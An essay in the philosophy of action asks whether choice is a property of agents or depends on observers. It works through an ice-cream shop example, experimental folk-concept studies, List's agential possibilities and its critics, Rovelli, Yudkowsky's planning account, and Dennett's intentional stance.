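# Is Choice a Feature of Agents or of How Observers Interpret Them?

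## What it means to ask whether choice depends on an observer

A choice is the selection of one option from at least two, made by an agent and not by chance or an outside force. An option is a course of action that counts as available to that agent. Somebody has to count the selection as the agent's own and the alternatives as available, and philosophers disagree about whether that person discovers a fact about the agent or helps to create it.

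Three things happen in an ice-cream shop. A customer looks at the vanilla and the chocolate and asks for vanilla. The room has cooled, so the thermostat switches on the heating. A man in the queue has a seizure, and his jerking arm knocks a cone to the floor. Each result would have been different under slightly different conditions, but people would ordinarily call only the order for vanilla a choice.

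The jerking arm is the easiest to exclude, because the man did not move it. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes in the United States, lists "a reflex or convulsion" among the things that are not voluntary acts. Australian law is similar. The Attorney-General's Department's *4.2 Voluntariness* gives the rule that conduct is voluntary only if it is a product of the person's will. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what there is to raising an arm besides the arm's going up. A natural answer is a desire and a belief that cause the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a case from Donald Davidson that counts against this answer. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens, so they cause the movement even though he never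 chose to let go.

Experiments on everyday usage suggest the same thing. Shepard and O'Grady (2016), in *What kinds of alternative possibilities are required of the folk concept(s)*, asked 60 English speakers in the United States to define "making a choice". Of the definitions, 92% mentioned alternatives or options, 58% mentioned evaluation, and 30% mentioned deciding or committing. In a later experiment, participants read about Jones, a voter with a brain chip that a neurosurgeon had implanted to guarantee a vote for Mayor Smith. Jones voted for Smith in both versions of the story. When the chip detected that he was about to decide otherwise and intervened, participants tended to deny that he made a choice. When the chip stayed idle because he was going to vote for Smith anyway, nearly all of them said that he did.

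The thermostat is harder to rule out. Nothing outside forces its switch the way the chip forces Jones, and it has two possible outputs. By the definitions above, it lacks evaluation, because it never weighs a warm room against a cold one. But the computer scientist McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine, provided that one does it conservatively. Anyone who agrees could say that the customer and the thermostat differ in degree, according to how useful it is to describe each as wanting things.

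By age 4, children have a basic understanding of choice and of what can constrain it, according to research that Wente (2016) describes. Researchers dispute what theory, if any, comes with that understanding. In *The folk psychology of free will*, Nichols argued that young children think of agents as causing their actions in a special sense, with the ability to have done otherwise. A published reply, *Are the folk agent-causationists*, denied that his data support this. Everyday usage therefore provides the three verdicts but no agreed account of what makes them right.

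### The duplicate test

An intrinsic property is one that a thing shares with every exact duplicate of itself, whatever surrounds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) discusses this test at length, and it goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Mass is intrinsic by this test, but being an uncle is not, because a perfect copy of an uncle in a world where nobody else exists would have the same mass but no nieces or nephews.

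Now suppose the customer is copied for the whole time from her first look at the tubs to her order, since a choice takes time. The copy is in a world with no other minds, at an identical counter where a machine fills the cone. She looks, hesitates and asks for vanilla. If she isn't choosing, it is hard to say what she lacks, because whatever happens in the original's brain also happens in hers.

That verdict has limited force for two reasons. The copy has a mind, so she could be her own observer. The story also removed only the other people, leaving the tubs and the machine, and an intrinsic property has to survive changes in those too. Removing everything else would not settle the matter either because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an object alone in its world has the property of being alone, which is not intrinsic. A better variation keeps the customer exactly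 as she is and changes something she knows nothing about. Suppose the chocolate tub is empty under its lid.

Shepard and O'Grady ran an experiment close to this. Participants read about Stephanie, a student who accepts a friend's invitation to go on a camping trip. In one version, the organisers had already cancelled the trip, but neither Stephanie nor her friend knew. Participants then rated, from 0 to 7, whether she made a choice to go and whether she had a choice to go. The cancellation did not change the ratings for "made a choice". It lowered the ratings for "had a choice" by about one standard deviation, although the average stayed on the "yes" side. (In versions where she declined the invitation, the cancellation also slightly lowered the ratings for "made a choice".) Another experiment varied a fact about Stephanie's own mind, namely whether she knew about the cancellation. When she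 knew and said yes anyway, the ratings for "made a choice" were well over a standard deviation lower than when she did not know.

These judgments come from small online samples, and they are evidence about people's concept of choice, which might itself be confused. Still, they suggest that "is choice intrinsic?" combines two questions. Shepard and O'Grady conclude that a person may be able to make a choice without having one. Making a choice looks close to intrinsic because it depends on what goes on in the chooser, while having a choice depends partly on outside circumstances, such as whether the trip is on.

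Even making a choice may depend on things outside the chooser's head. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether the content of a thought depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties, and Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that it does not. If he is right, a duplicate of the customer who wanted vanilla, living in a world that never contained vanilla, might go through the same motions without wanting vanilla. It would then be unclear whether the duplicate chose the same thing.

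### Four candidate answers

Choice might, like mass, be intrinsic to whatever has it. On this view, everything that makes the order a choice lies within the customer, who represents two flavours, compares them and settles on one. The empty tub doesn't count against this view, because the alternatives that matter are the ones she considers. The thermostat and the jerking arm don't qualify as choosing, because of what does or does not happen inside them.

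Or choice might be relational, like weight. The customer would weigh about a sixth as much on the moon as on Earth, though her mass would be the same, because weight depends on what is pulling on her. Choice would be relational in the same way if her options depend on the tubs, the prices and the locks on the doors. Relational properties can be real and independent of observers, though people sometimes assume otherwise. Rocks had weight before there was anyone to lift them, and something can be six metres from a rhododendron, to use one of the encyclopedia's examples, without anyone observing it. A relational account of choice can likewise do without observers. It implies only that nobody can tell what options a person had by examining that person alone.

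A third possibility is that choice is relative to a level of description, as velocity is relative to a frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at zero relative to her seat. The question of how fast she is moving has no answer until a frame is specified, but then it has exactly one, which she can get wrong. Determinism is the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. It doesn't imply that anyone could predict what happens, or that it would happen whatever anybody did. Whether determinism is true remains unsettled, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*. If it is true, a complete description of the shop, particle by particle, leaves only one outcome open. A coarser description, of a woman who likes both flavours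 and has the money for either, leaves two. Christian List calls actions that remain open at the agent's own level agential possibilities.

The analogy is weakest on the question of who picks the level. A frame of reference needs no physicist to set it up. If levels of description are like that, choice is relative to a level but still independent of observers. If a level counts only because somebody finds it useful, choice does depend on an observer. Another of Davidson's examples shows that something can be relative to a description without depending on an observer. A man flips a switch, which turns on the light and also alerts a burglar he does not know about. On Davidson's account this is a single action, intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under "alerting the burglar". The man's own reason for flipping the switch makes the difference, regardless of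 who is watching.

On the fourth answer, choice resembles money. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, distinguishes features of reality that exist independently of us, such as mass and gravitational attraction, from those that are observer-relative, such as a piece of paper's being a twenty-dollar bill. People have to treat the paper as money, because its physics and chemistry alone don't make it money. If interpretation constitutes choice in a similar way, then the customer chose because an interpreter attributes a choice to her, or would. The best-known related idea is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* contrasts Dennett's view, that attributing mental states is appropriate when it supports successful predictions, with the view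 of most defenders of the standard theory of action, which explains intentional action by its mental causes. These defenders require that the agent really have the right internal states.

Searle's rough test for observer-relativity is whether the thing could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The test needs adjusting for choice, because removing all conscious agents removes the customer as well as the onlookers. That is why the duplicate's world had no *other* minds in it. Searle himself calls the test insufficient, because the attitudes that turn paper into money are not themselves observer-relative. Someone can think "this is a twenty-dollar bill" whether or not anyone else thinks that she thinks it. So a person who says that interpretation makes choices needs to explain the interpreter's own attitudes. Either some minds have their attitudes without being interpreted,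 which raises the question of why the customer's mind is not one of them, or every interpreter needs another interpreter.

The words "or would" also matter a great deal. Something is money only if people actually accept it, so in a world where nobody ever thought of money, a banknote would be only paper. Most people drawn to an interpretive account of choice require only that the customer could be interpreted as choosing, just as sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. On that version, her duplicate chooses even in a world without other minds, and the interpreter is a way to specify which patterns count as choice. The view is then much closer to the relational one than the comparison with money suggests.

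### Knowing of a choice and there being one

Anyone who finds out that the customer chose vanilla has to observe something, such as her words, her face, or perhaps a brain scan. This need for evidence does not show that choices depend on observers. A geologist has to examine a rock to find out its age, but the rock was just as old before she arrived. Similarly, if the customer picks vanilla from her own freezer at midnight and nobody else ever hears of it, it does not follow that she made no choice. Interpretivists argue for the further premise that this conclusion needs, which is that there is nothing more to choosing than what an interpreter could correctly attribute.

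A fact can also depend on observers for its existence and still be something an observer can get wrong. Searle separates how a fact exists from how people can know it. The claim that Rembrandt was born in 1606 is true or false regardless of anyone's attitudes, while the claim that he was a better painter than Rubens is a matter of opinion. Facts about money exist only because of human attitudes, but people can be wrong about them just as they can about Rembrandt's birth date. A person who takes a forged bill for a real one is mistaken. So even if interpretation constitutes choice, a particular observer can be wrong about whether someone chose. Suppose the man with the seizure had been at an auction and the auctioneer took his jerking arm for a bid. The auctioneer would have been wrong to see a choice, and an interpretivist can agree, because an interpreter who knew about the seizure would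 withdraw the attribution.

The same confusion appears in discussions of determinism. Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated the thesis with an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from the present, and Karl Popper later defined determinism by predictability. But prediction requires a predictor, and the future might be fixed even if no finite being inside a world anything like ours could carry out Laplace's calculation. In *What Is Determinism*, Steward (2021) makes a related objection to the definition now standard among philosophers of free will, on which statements about one time and about the laws entail every truth about later times. Entailment is a relation between statements, but she argues that people are troubled by a stronger claim about the world itself, that its past states might *necessitate* later ones.

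### What hangs on the answer

The question matters most obviously for responsibility. The man in the queue owes nobody an apology for the cone, but a customer who swept it off the counter on purpose would. Merely describing someone as having chosen can increase blame. Shepard and O'Grady describe an experiment by Ogletree, Archer and Hill in which participants read about a student whose grades suffered in a dormitory full of late-night parties. Participants blamed the student more when the story said the student had chosen to live there than when it didn't mention choice. If choices exist independently of observers, such judgments can be checked against whether the person actually chose. If interpretation constitutes choices, a court that finds that the accused chose is partly making it so, and the accused may reasonably ask why the court's interpretation should count rather than someone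 else's.

The question also affects whose preferences deserve weight. A shopkeeper who hands the customer chocolate has let her down a little, but nobody thinks that opening a window frustrates the thermostat. If the difference lies inside them, or in how they relate to their surroundings, then a creature's preferences could matter even if no one had ever thought of it as choosing anything. If being a chooser requires an actual interpreter, a creature would have no claim to consideration until someone found it useful to describe it as wanting something.

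## What makes an option available

Saying that the customer chose vanilla implies that chocolate was open to her. An option can be closed for ordinary reasons, such as an empty tub or a locked freezer. Determinism would close every alternative to what anyone actually does. If it is true, the state of the world long before the shop opened had already fixed her order, even if all the tubs were full.

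In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that determinism threatens agency itself and not only free will. *Agential possibilities* (List 2023) summarises her argument. In her view, agents settle matters that were unsettled until they acted. The customer's order, for example, settles whether the next cone will be vanilla or chocolate. In a deterministic universe, earlier events would already have settled the flavour, so the customer would have nothing left to settle. Steward concludes that either the universe is indeterministic or it contains no agents.

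Some philosophers would reply that she has built free will into her definition of agency. List considers that largely a dispute about words. The agency that matters when people hold each other responsible does seem to involve settling things. For example, a defence lawyer who could show that the accused had no way to settle matters differently would have a good case.

Philosophers have responded to this problem in several ways. Paul and Patricia Churchland deny that the traditional idea of intentional agency has any place in science. Karin Boxer keeps agency but drops the requirement that an agent close off possibilities that were open. Steward rejects determinism. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics would support her, but chance would not obviously help. If a random event among the customer's neurons tipped her towards vanilla, the future would have been open, but it is unclear that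 she would have been the one who closed off the alternatives.

### One physical future, two agent-level futures

List accepts that agents need alternatives but denies that determinism would take them away. He argues that nobody can explain human behaviour without treating people as agents, and that explaining it this way presupposes that they had alternatives. He calls these alternatives agential possibilities. They are compatible with physical determinism, he says, because "possible for the agent" and "physically possible" mean different things.

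A more familiar way to reconcile alternatives with determinism is to read "she could have ordered chocolate" as "if she had tried to, she would have succeeded". That conditional can be true in a deterministic world, but List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, thinks it is too easy to satisfy. A customer might be so obsessed with vanilla that she could never even try to order anything else. The conditional would still be true of her, because the assistant would have served her chocolate if she had asked. List also thinks a general disposition is not enough. A pianist who usually plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition still has the disposition to play it well, even though she can do little about freezing there. He wants it to have been possible for the customer to order chocolate, without any "if".

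The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that "can" always carries an unspoken "in view of". For example, in view of the available transport, a traveller can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus, but in view of her bank balance, perhaps only by bus. List applies this to agents. He argues that when people say Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the full physical history of the world up to the stabbing.

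He makes the idea precise with a simple model. A history *h* assigns a state of the world to each time, and the laws of physics allow only some histories. Something is possible at time *t* in history *h* if it happens in at least one allowed history that matches *h* up to *t*. Under determinism, any two allowed histories that match up to *t* match forever, so nothing is possible except what actually happens.

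List then adds a mapping, σ, from physical states to agent-level states. An agent-level state describes a person and her surroundings in the terms of a theory of human behaviour. Agent-level states cannot differ unless the underlying physical states differ, but many physical states correspond to the same agent-level state, just as many arrangements of molecules give a room the same temperature. Applying σ to every moment of every physical history produces a set of agent-level histories, and the same definition of possibility applies to them. Two physical histories that differ from the beginning may have the same agent-level description until *t* and different ones afterwards.

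Gebharter (2020) gives a numerical example in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, although he built it to argue against List. His states are numbers, and the ice cream is added here as an illustration. The customer's world is in one of three microstates when she comes in, and each microstate leads to exactly one order.

| Microstate on arrival | Probability | Agent-level state until she orders | Order |
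|---|---|---|---|
| m0 | 0.2 | likes only vanilla | vanilla |
| m1 | 0.3 | likes both | vanilla |
| m2 | 0.5 | likes both | chocolate |

Each microstate has one outcome, so the physics never branches. But m1 and m2 are the same state at the agent's level, "likes both", and that state has two possible successors. Given only that she likes both, the probability of vanilla is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375, and the probability of chocolate is 0.625. Suppose she was in m1 and ordered vanilla. It was still agentially possible for her to order chocolate, because the history that starts from m2 matches hers at the agent's level until she speaks.

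The drawback is that the history in which she orders chocolate has a different microscopic past, all the way back. Other compatibilists who keep the ability to do otherwise deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and many philosophers think this concedes too much, according to *No Easy Compatibilism*. List's version looks milder because he holds constant everything about the past that a theory of human behaviour would include, and lets only the rest vary.

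### Who picks the grouping

Whether the customer's future forks depends on which microstates are grouped together. If m1 and m2 are in separate groups, the fork disappears. Almost anything has options when enough states are grouped together. For example, if "a boulder on a hilltop" is a single state, the boulder could roll down either side. Once someone has specified a grouping, whether the histories fork is a plain fact, so if options depend on observers, they can do so only through the grouping.

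List leaves the grouping to our best theory of human agency, which at present he takes to be some psychologically refined version of decision theory. He does so because of a general policy about what exists, which he calls the naturalistic ontological attitude. We consult physics to find out whether electrons are real, and we should likewise consult the sciences of human behaviour to find out whether people have options. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* turns this policy into an argument with two premises. The first is that our best explanations of behaviour depict people as having alternatives, and that this depiction is both indispensable and compatible with the rest of science. The second is that we are at least provisionally entitled to regard as real whatever is indispensable in that way.

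List gives the example of two taxi rides. One driver takes him to Victoria Station, and the next day another takes him to King's Cross. It is easy to say what the rides have in common in terms of agents: each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there. It would be extremely hard to say in purely physical terms. List compares a sceptic who denies that options exist because there are none among the particles to someone who denies that unemployment exists because it isn't part of quantum mechanics.

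The taxi rides are more direct evidence for beliefs and intentions than for alternatives. To support alternatives as well, List points out that explanations citing beliefs and intentions are usually contrastive. They tell us why someone voted for one party *rather than* another, which would be a pointless question if only one vote had been possible. Decision theory also begins with a set of available actions, and adding or removing an action that nobody takes can change its predictions.

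A critic might still say that the theory needs only the options the agent imagines. List replies that decision theorists have separate terms for those. A "consideration set" contains the options a person pays attention to, and the term would be pointless unless she could choose from a larger set, whether or not she noticed it.

But an economist who lists chocolate among the customer's options could mean only that she would get it if she asked. It is less clear that the economist must also assume that the customer's whole psychology leaves it possible for her to ask. List relies here on existing theories, which allow for weakness of will and for choices against one's preferences. On these theories, even a full statement of what the customer believes and prefers does not determine what she will do.

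He accepts that his argument would fail if psychologists arrived at a truly deterministic theory, on which a person's agent-level state left only one action possible. People would then lack the ability to do otherwise. He thinks this unlikely, because genes, upbringing, education and similar factors explain only part of the variation in how people behave. Better prediction alone would not refute the argument. If the customer's record makes vanilla 98% likely, chocolate is improbable but still possible. The argument would also fail if a unified physics made psychological descriptions unnecessary. Neither outcome would depend on anyone's taste. On this account, nobody can give the boulder options by describing it loosely, because no good explanation of boulders treats them as agents.

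The thermostat has a fork too, because "the room is at about 18 degrees" covers microstates in which the heating comes on and others in which it doesn't. But List's definition of free will also requires intentional agency and actions caused by mental states. Distinguishing choosers from other things therefore depends mostly on the theory of agency rather than on the fork.

List treats explanatory success as a sign that a level is real, not as what makes it real. On his view, people had options before there were any psychologists, even though the phrase "our best theory" refers to observers. If List is right, the grouping is as independent of observers as the boundary between species or the temperature of a lake.

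### Does the microstate close the options anyway?

Gebharter questions spreading the probabilities in the table over three microstates. He argues that the past and the laws have fixed which microstate the world is in, so one of the three probabilities has to be 1 and the others 0. If m1 has probability 1, the customer is certain to order vanilla, and only one agent-level history remains. Only one history remains with m0 or m2 as well. Spreading the probabilities makes sense as a description of what somebody knows, and it would explain why the customer *feels* free, but List wants to show that she is free. Gebharter concludes that List's own assumptions make the agent level deterministic too, because the argument needs only determinism at the micro level and the premise that the microstate fixes the agent-level state.

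List answers the similar objection that indeterminism at a higher level is just ignorance of the microstate. He says this only repeats what he has already granted, that the physics is deterministic. Indeterminism at the agent's level means that the agent-level state has more than one possible successor, and a statement that brings in the microstate is no longer about that level. He adds that there may be no bottom level. He and Marcus Pivato showed that a world could coherently have an endless descending series of levels, deterministic at the even-numbered ones and indeterministic at the odd-numbered ones. Such a world would be deterministic or indeterministic only relative to a particular level.

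List's argument seems logically stronger. The world is in exactly one microstate at any time, whether or not its laws are deterministic, so one of the probabilities is 1 because Gebharter holds the microstate constant, not because of determinism. Whether to hold it constant is the point in dispute. A later paper, *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (Sekatskaya and Gebharter, 2024), defines having alternatives as having access to one possible world in which the agent performs the act and another in which she doesn't. List could accept that definition and still disagree about what to hold fixed when deciding which worlds the agent has access to.

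A consistent definition may still fail to capture what people mean. Wright, in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, grants that List's model works and tests it on a small deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom passes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surrounding surface. Tiny differences between firings determine which light comes on. Someone who watches only the lights sees sometimes red and sometimes green, so by List's definition both are possible every time. But when a firing has ended in red, Wright finds it very hard to say that the green light could have come on instead, once we know where that particular atom was heading. We can still make the weaker claim that firings like this one sometimes end in green.

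He then adds a detector that measures each atom's velocity after release. Over many trials, scientists learn which readings precede which colour, and can then know the colour in advance. Wright thinks people are no different in principle. Suppose someone in London wonders on Friday night whether to visit a friend in Manchester, but stays at home to work. If the atoms of her body were always going to be in London on Saturday, it is hard to see how she could have gone, since she would have had to go without them.

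The reply from List that Wright reports concerns a different criticism, about responsibility. Wright argues that the options a theory uses to explain behaviour may not be the kind that would justify blame, just as an anthropologist can explain an ancient ritual without justifying it. List replied in correspondence that responsibility belongs to the level of intentional agency, so whether someone had alternatives should be judged at that level. Wright agrees about the level but says this does not answer his criticism, because ordinary blame may require more than the theory's options provide.

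A defender of List could reply to the slit case that nobody explains the lights by saying that they had options, so the fork between red and green lacks the explanatory support that the customer's fork has. That weakens the comparison, but the detector raises another problem. A reading on a dial is a macroscopic fact, so two firings with different readings are in different macroscopic states. By List's own definition, green was then not possible on a firing whose dial predicted red. Suppose a perfect brain scanner in the back room of the ice-cream shop prints "vanilla" a minute before the customer orders. List includes the agent's surroundings in the agent-level state. If the printout is part of her surroundings, she has lost an option because of a slip of paper that she never sees. He could reply that no sensible theory of agency would include the slip. That seems right, and a good reason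 to exclude it is that it plays no part in how she decides. The reason can't be that the slip is too small to notice, since it is macroscopic, like the reading on the dial.

### Openness as a gap in somebody's model

Perhaps "open" describes the state of somebody's knowledge after all. The physicist Carlo Rovelli comes close to this view in *Agency in Physics* (2020), where he holds that agency belongs to a way of describing events that ignores some of the physical links between them. When physicists say that compressing a gas heats it, the agent may be a hand on a piston or a wind that drives air down a mountainside. Either one counts as an agent because the description of the gas leaves out what moved it. A computer that controls a door is also an agent, but we could reconstruct its workings. Rovelli calls a man who decides whether to open the door an independent agent, because the man's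 internal dynamics are "too complex for us to reconstruct".

Rovelli's account of choice has almost the same structure as List's. The macroscopic history has N possible continuations, which agree until the agent acts and differ afterwards. Each is compatible with a great many microscopic histories, so the account is consistent with determinism. Unlike List, Rovelli takes the point where the continuations diverge to be where an approximate description, in the macroscopic variables we have access to, is no longer enough to tell what comes next. He thinks people's sense of an open future correctly reflects the fact that they can affect the macroscopic future but not the macroscopic past, and he doesn't call the openness an illusion.

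Rovelli also argues that picking one of N alternatives, which generates log₂ N bits of information, requires a rise in entropy. In his model, a warm body occasionally passes a little heat to one of the N parts of a colder one. That part is then warmer than the rest for a while, and nobody could have predicted from the macroscopic state which part it would be. Rovelli counts this as an example of agency. He derives the condition that, to choose between two alternatives, an agent must have excess thermal energy much greater than the average energy per degree of freedom in its surroundings. This condition applies to anything that selects, including people, but a warm stone can satisfy it too, so like List's fork, it doesn't distinguish choosers from everything else.

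An informal note, *Choiciness*, applies the idea of a gap to an observer, Bob, who is trying to predict Alice. Sometimes his model of her leaves a single course of action, or at least a strong default, as when she is in a straitjacket in a locked cell, running from a rabid dog, or taking her usual route to work. At other times it leaves several, and the situation looks to him like a genuine choice. For example, Bob knows that Alice is slightly hungry and likes sweet things, so he expects her to have ice cream, but he can't say whether she will have vanilla or chocolate. If she keeps ordering vanilla, he adds this to his model as a constraint and calls it a preference. "Choiciness nominalism" is the view that choice is only a useful device in Bob's mind and need not correspond to anything in Alice.

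Oddly, this view implies that the better Bob knows Alice, the less she chooses. She chose vanilla on her first visit, but by her fiftieth Bob expects it, so she no longer chooses it, even if she deliberates just as long. A nominalist can say that on her first visit Alice chose relative to Bob but not relative to her sister, who knew her tastes all along. But then her sister could never hold her responsible for anything she did in character. Even the note says it "feels a bit fraught" to claim that a commuter on her usual route has no choice. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "here I stand; I can do no other" when he reaffirmed his criticism of the Church. List interprets this as meaning that he could not do otherwise without betraying his values. Anyone who knew him well could have predicted what he would do, yet he took full responsibility for it.

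The man with the seizure shows that unpredictability isn't sufficient either. Bob could not have predicted the seizure, and nothing in the shop caused it, but nobody thinks the man chose to knock over the cone. *Choiciness* suggests that people imagine genuine choices coming from an internal space, and adds that this space cannot be a region of the brain, because a seizure could start inside any region. Rovelli's definition doesn't exclude the seizure, since he holds that it makes no difference to the physics whether a computation about possible futures, a random process or sheer complexity produces the fork. This limits how far his answer extends but doesn't make it wrong, because he was asking what agency requires and why it points towards the future.

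List also has some trouble with the seizure. The state "standing in the queue, likes both" can lead to an order or to a convulsion, so both are agentially possible. He insists that indeterminism differs from randomness because theories of agency represent people as choosing between options, not as randomising devices. The theories do represent people this way, but the formal definition of agential possibility doesn't include it. In a footnote, List records a repair suggested by David Storrs-Fox, on which an agent is able to do something only if it is agentially possible *and* she would succeed if she tried. People cannot ordinarily have a seizure by trying, so the convulsion is no longer an option. List sets the matter aside for simplicity, but some such condition looks necessary, and it brings back the conditional he had rejected, now as a supplement.

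The opposite case is a being that predicts everything, like the intelligence that Laplace imagined. Its model of any agent has no gaps, so a nominalist must say that, relative to this being, nobody ever chooses. List can say that the being could still apply σ to all the histories that the laws allow and correctly see that Alice's agent-level history forks. But the being has no practical need for the grouping, since it can predict every taxi ride from the particles. So if the grouping gets its authority from our need for it, List's options also depend on what kinds of observers there are. List would presumably answer that a being that attended only to particles would miss something real that the two taxi rides have in common.

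### What the deliberator treats as open

Alice has to decide what to order, while Bob only waits to find out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, starts from Alice's side. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what "could" means for a system that is making a plan. Some of the earliest AI programs searched for a series of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. One method keeps a collection of states that the program knows how to reach. It treats the basic actions as available from the start and keeps adding the states they lead to. If a driver knows how to get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, then she can reach Berkeley, whether or not she ever goes. Yudkowsky suggests that brains keep track of something similar, and that the feeling of being able to reach a state is the brain labelling it as reachable.

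A system searching in this way has to suppose that it will take one action, work out what would follow, do the same for the others, and compare the results. Only one of these suppositions will turn out to be true, and the system can't determine which until it has finished. A deterministic system can do all of this. On Yudkowsky's reading, a man who will never want to jump off a cliff *could* still jump, even if it is physically impossible that he will. Gary Drescher calls a device that selects its actions in roughly this way a choice machine.

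This account handles both test cases well. Yudkowsky points out that someone who could have a heart attack at any time cannot have one any time he wants. The man's seizure was possible only in the sense that it had some probability, and he never treated it as something to do in any of his searches. A perfect predictor makes no difference, because Alice still has to compare the flavours and her search doesn't use the scanner's slip of paper in the back room.

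However, Alice may treat chocolate as reachable in her search when the tub is actually empty. Judging by Shepard and O'Grady's results for the cancelled trip, people would probably say that she made a choice, though they might be less sure that she had one. List objects to any account that reduces options to what the agent believes is possible, because if only one option is ever really possible, everyone who deliberates is mistaken. Yudkowsky avoids this conclusion by reading "could" as "could if I wanted". When the tub is full, Alice would in fact get chocolate if she asked for it. But on this reading, the customer with the obsession also could have chocolate, even though she can never want it, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks that a compulsion removes options.

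Yudkowsky concludes more generally that possibility is in the mind. No arrangement of three apples on a table amounts to there possibly being four. If he is right, whether an option is open depends on the chooser's own mind rather than an observer's. A duplicate of Alice in a world with no other people would run the same search over the same two flavours.

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn made the stronger claim that a person who is deciding what to do cannot coherently assign probabilities to the acts she is deciding between. One argument for this is that bets, a standard way to measure someone's confidence, don't work well here. If Alice stands to win ten pounds by ordering vanilla, she has a new reason to order it, so the odds she accepts are a poor measure of how likely she thought it was beforehand. And if she were already certain that she would not have chocolate, she would no longer be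 deciding whether to have it.

The argument about bets seems to show only that bets are a poor way to measure the probability a person gives to her own action, because betting can change that probability. It doesn't show that she had no probability to measure. Contrary to Levi and Spohn, Yudkowsky assumes that people who are still evaluating an action give it at least a small probability, since otherwise they wouldn't bother to evaluate it. The point about certainty is more persuasive, but it doesn't rule out lesser degrees of confidence. If Alice has ordered vanilla on forty-nine visits, she can be fairly confident, as she looks at the tubs, that she will order it again. She can't use that forecast in place of deciding, because it predicts the result of a comparison she hasn't finished making.

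## Treating a system as a chooser in order to predict it

Bob can't observe the comparison Alice is making in front of the tubs. He can still predict her order by taking Dennett's intentional stance and asking what someone with her tastes ought to choose from those tubs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted from this stance over a wide range of cases. He says little there about choice itself, but the predictor ends by picking one act from those open to the system, so his account extends naturally to choosing.

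### Three predictions of one chess move

Suppose a woman is playing against a chess computer and wonders whether it will take her knight. To predict its move from the intentional stance, she first decides to treat the computer as a rational agent. She then assigns it the beliefs it ought to have, such as where the pieces are and what would follow if it took the knight. Next, she assigns it the desires it ought to have, which are to win and therefore to keep its rook. Finally, she works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The computer would eventually lose its rook if it took the knight, so she predicts that it won't take it.

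A programmer with the source code could make the same prediction from the design stance. Assuming that the program works as intended, he follows its instructions for scoring moves and finds that a bishop move scores highest. He doesn't need to know what the chips are made of, but his method fails if the machine is faulty. Dennett's example is an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium, whose behaviour nobody could predict from its design. An engineer who takes the physical stance starts from the voltage in every circuit and applies the laws of physics. This method works even for a broken computer, but the calculation would be impractically long.

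The player's method is by far the fastest of the three and also the riskiest. A typical position has many legal moves, and perhaps half a dozen have some merit, so she can usually shorten the list but not reduce it to one.

Everyone uses the strategy on other people all the time. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume that a person believes whatever truths are relevant to her interests and available from her experience. His rule for desires is to assume that she wants familiar things such as survival, comfort and food, and whatever she thinks will help her get them. The predictor starts by assuming that she is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as needed. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation. For example, a man who thinks there is a snake on the barstool may have hallucinated it, but he still has to be right about many other things, including that he is in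 a bar.

Speech complicates this, because people often have to say something more specific than what they want. Dennett imagines a waiter who asks a customer how many baked beans he would like. Similarly, someone ordering ice cream may have no preference about cones until the server asks her to name a type. Once she says "waffle", she has an interest in getting a waffle cone, so her order helped to produce the desire as well as being the best evidence of it.

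One can make the strategy fit almost anything. The lectern in Dennett's lecture room might believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and want to stay there, in which case it should stay put, as it does. He rules this out because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and invented the beliefs to match. The thermostat is only a slightly better candidate. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so its "belief" is hardly about temperature. Dennett imagines adding eyes that notice shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop for fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes, until in practice only one interpretation fits. He finds no point at which real belief begins. On this account the customer and the thermostat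 differ only in degree, but the difference is enormous and lies in how each is connected to its surroundings.

### What the Martians miss

Dennett places himself between two views of belief. One compares having a belief to having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can only make good guesses about. The other compares it to having style or talent, which depends partly on what the judge cares about. He says that belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone who uses the intentional strategy can detect it, and that only the strategy's success can confirm it.

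Robert Nozick objected that this makes belief depend on the observer's limitations. Suppose Martians arrive who can track every particle on Wall Street and predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average, without needing to think of anybody as wanting or believing anything. If people count as believers because treating them that way is useful, then they seem to be believers for one another but not for the Martians.

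Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords without seeing that countless other movements, by him or by another broker, would have affected the market in the same way. List makes the same point with two taxi rides.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. A woman answers the telephone, and the human hears her tell her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate a vast number of things to reach it, including that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and avoid a collision. The prediction looks like magic to the Martian because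 the human knows nothing about the intersection.

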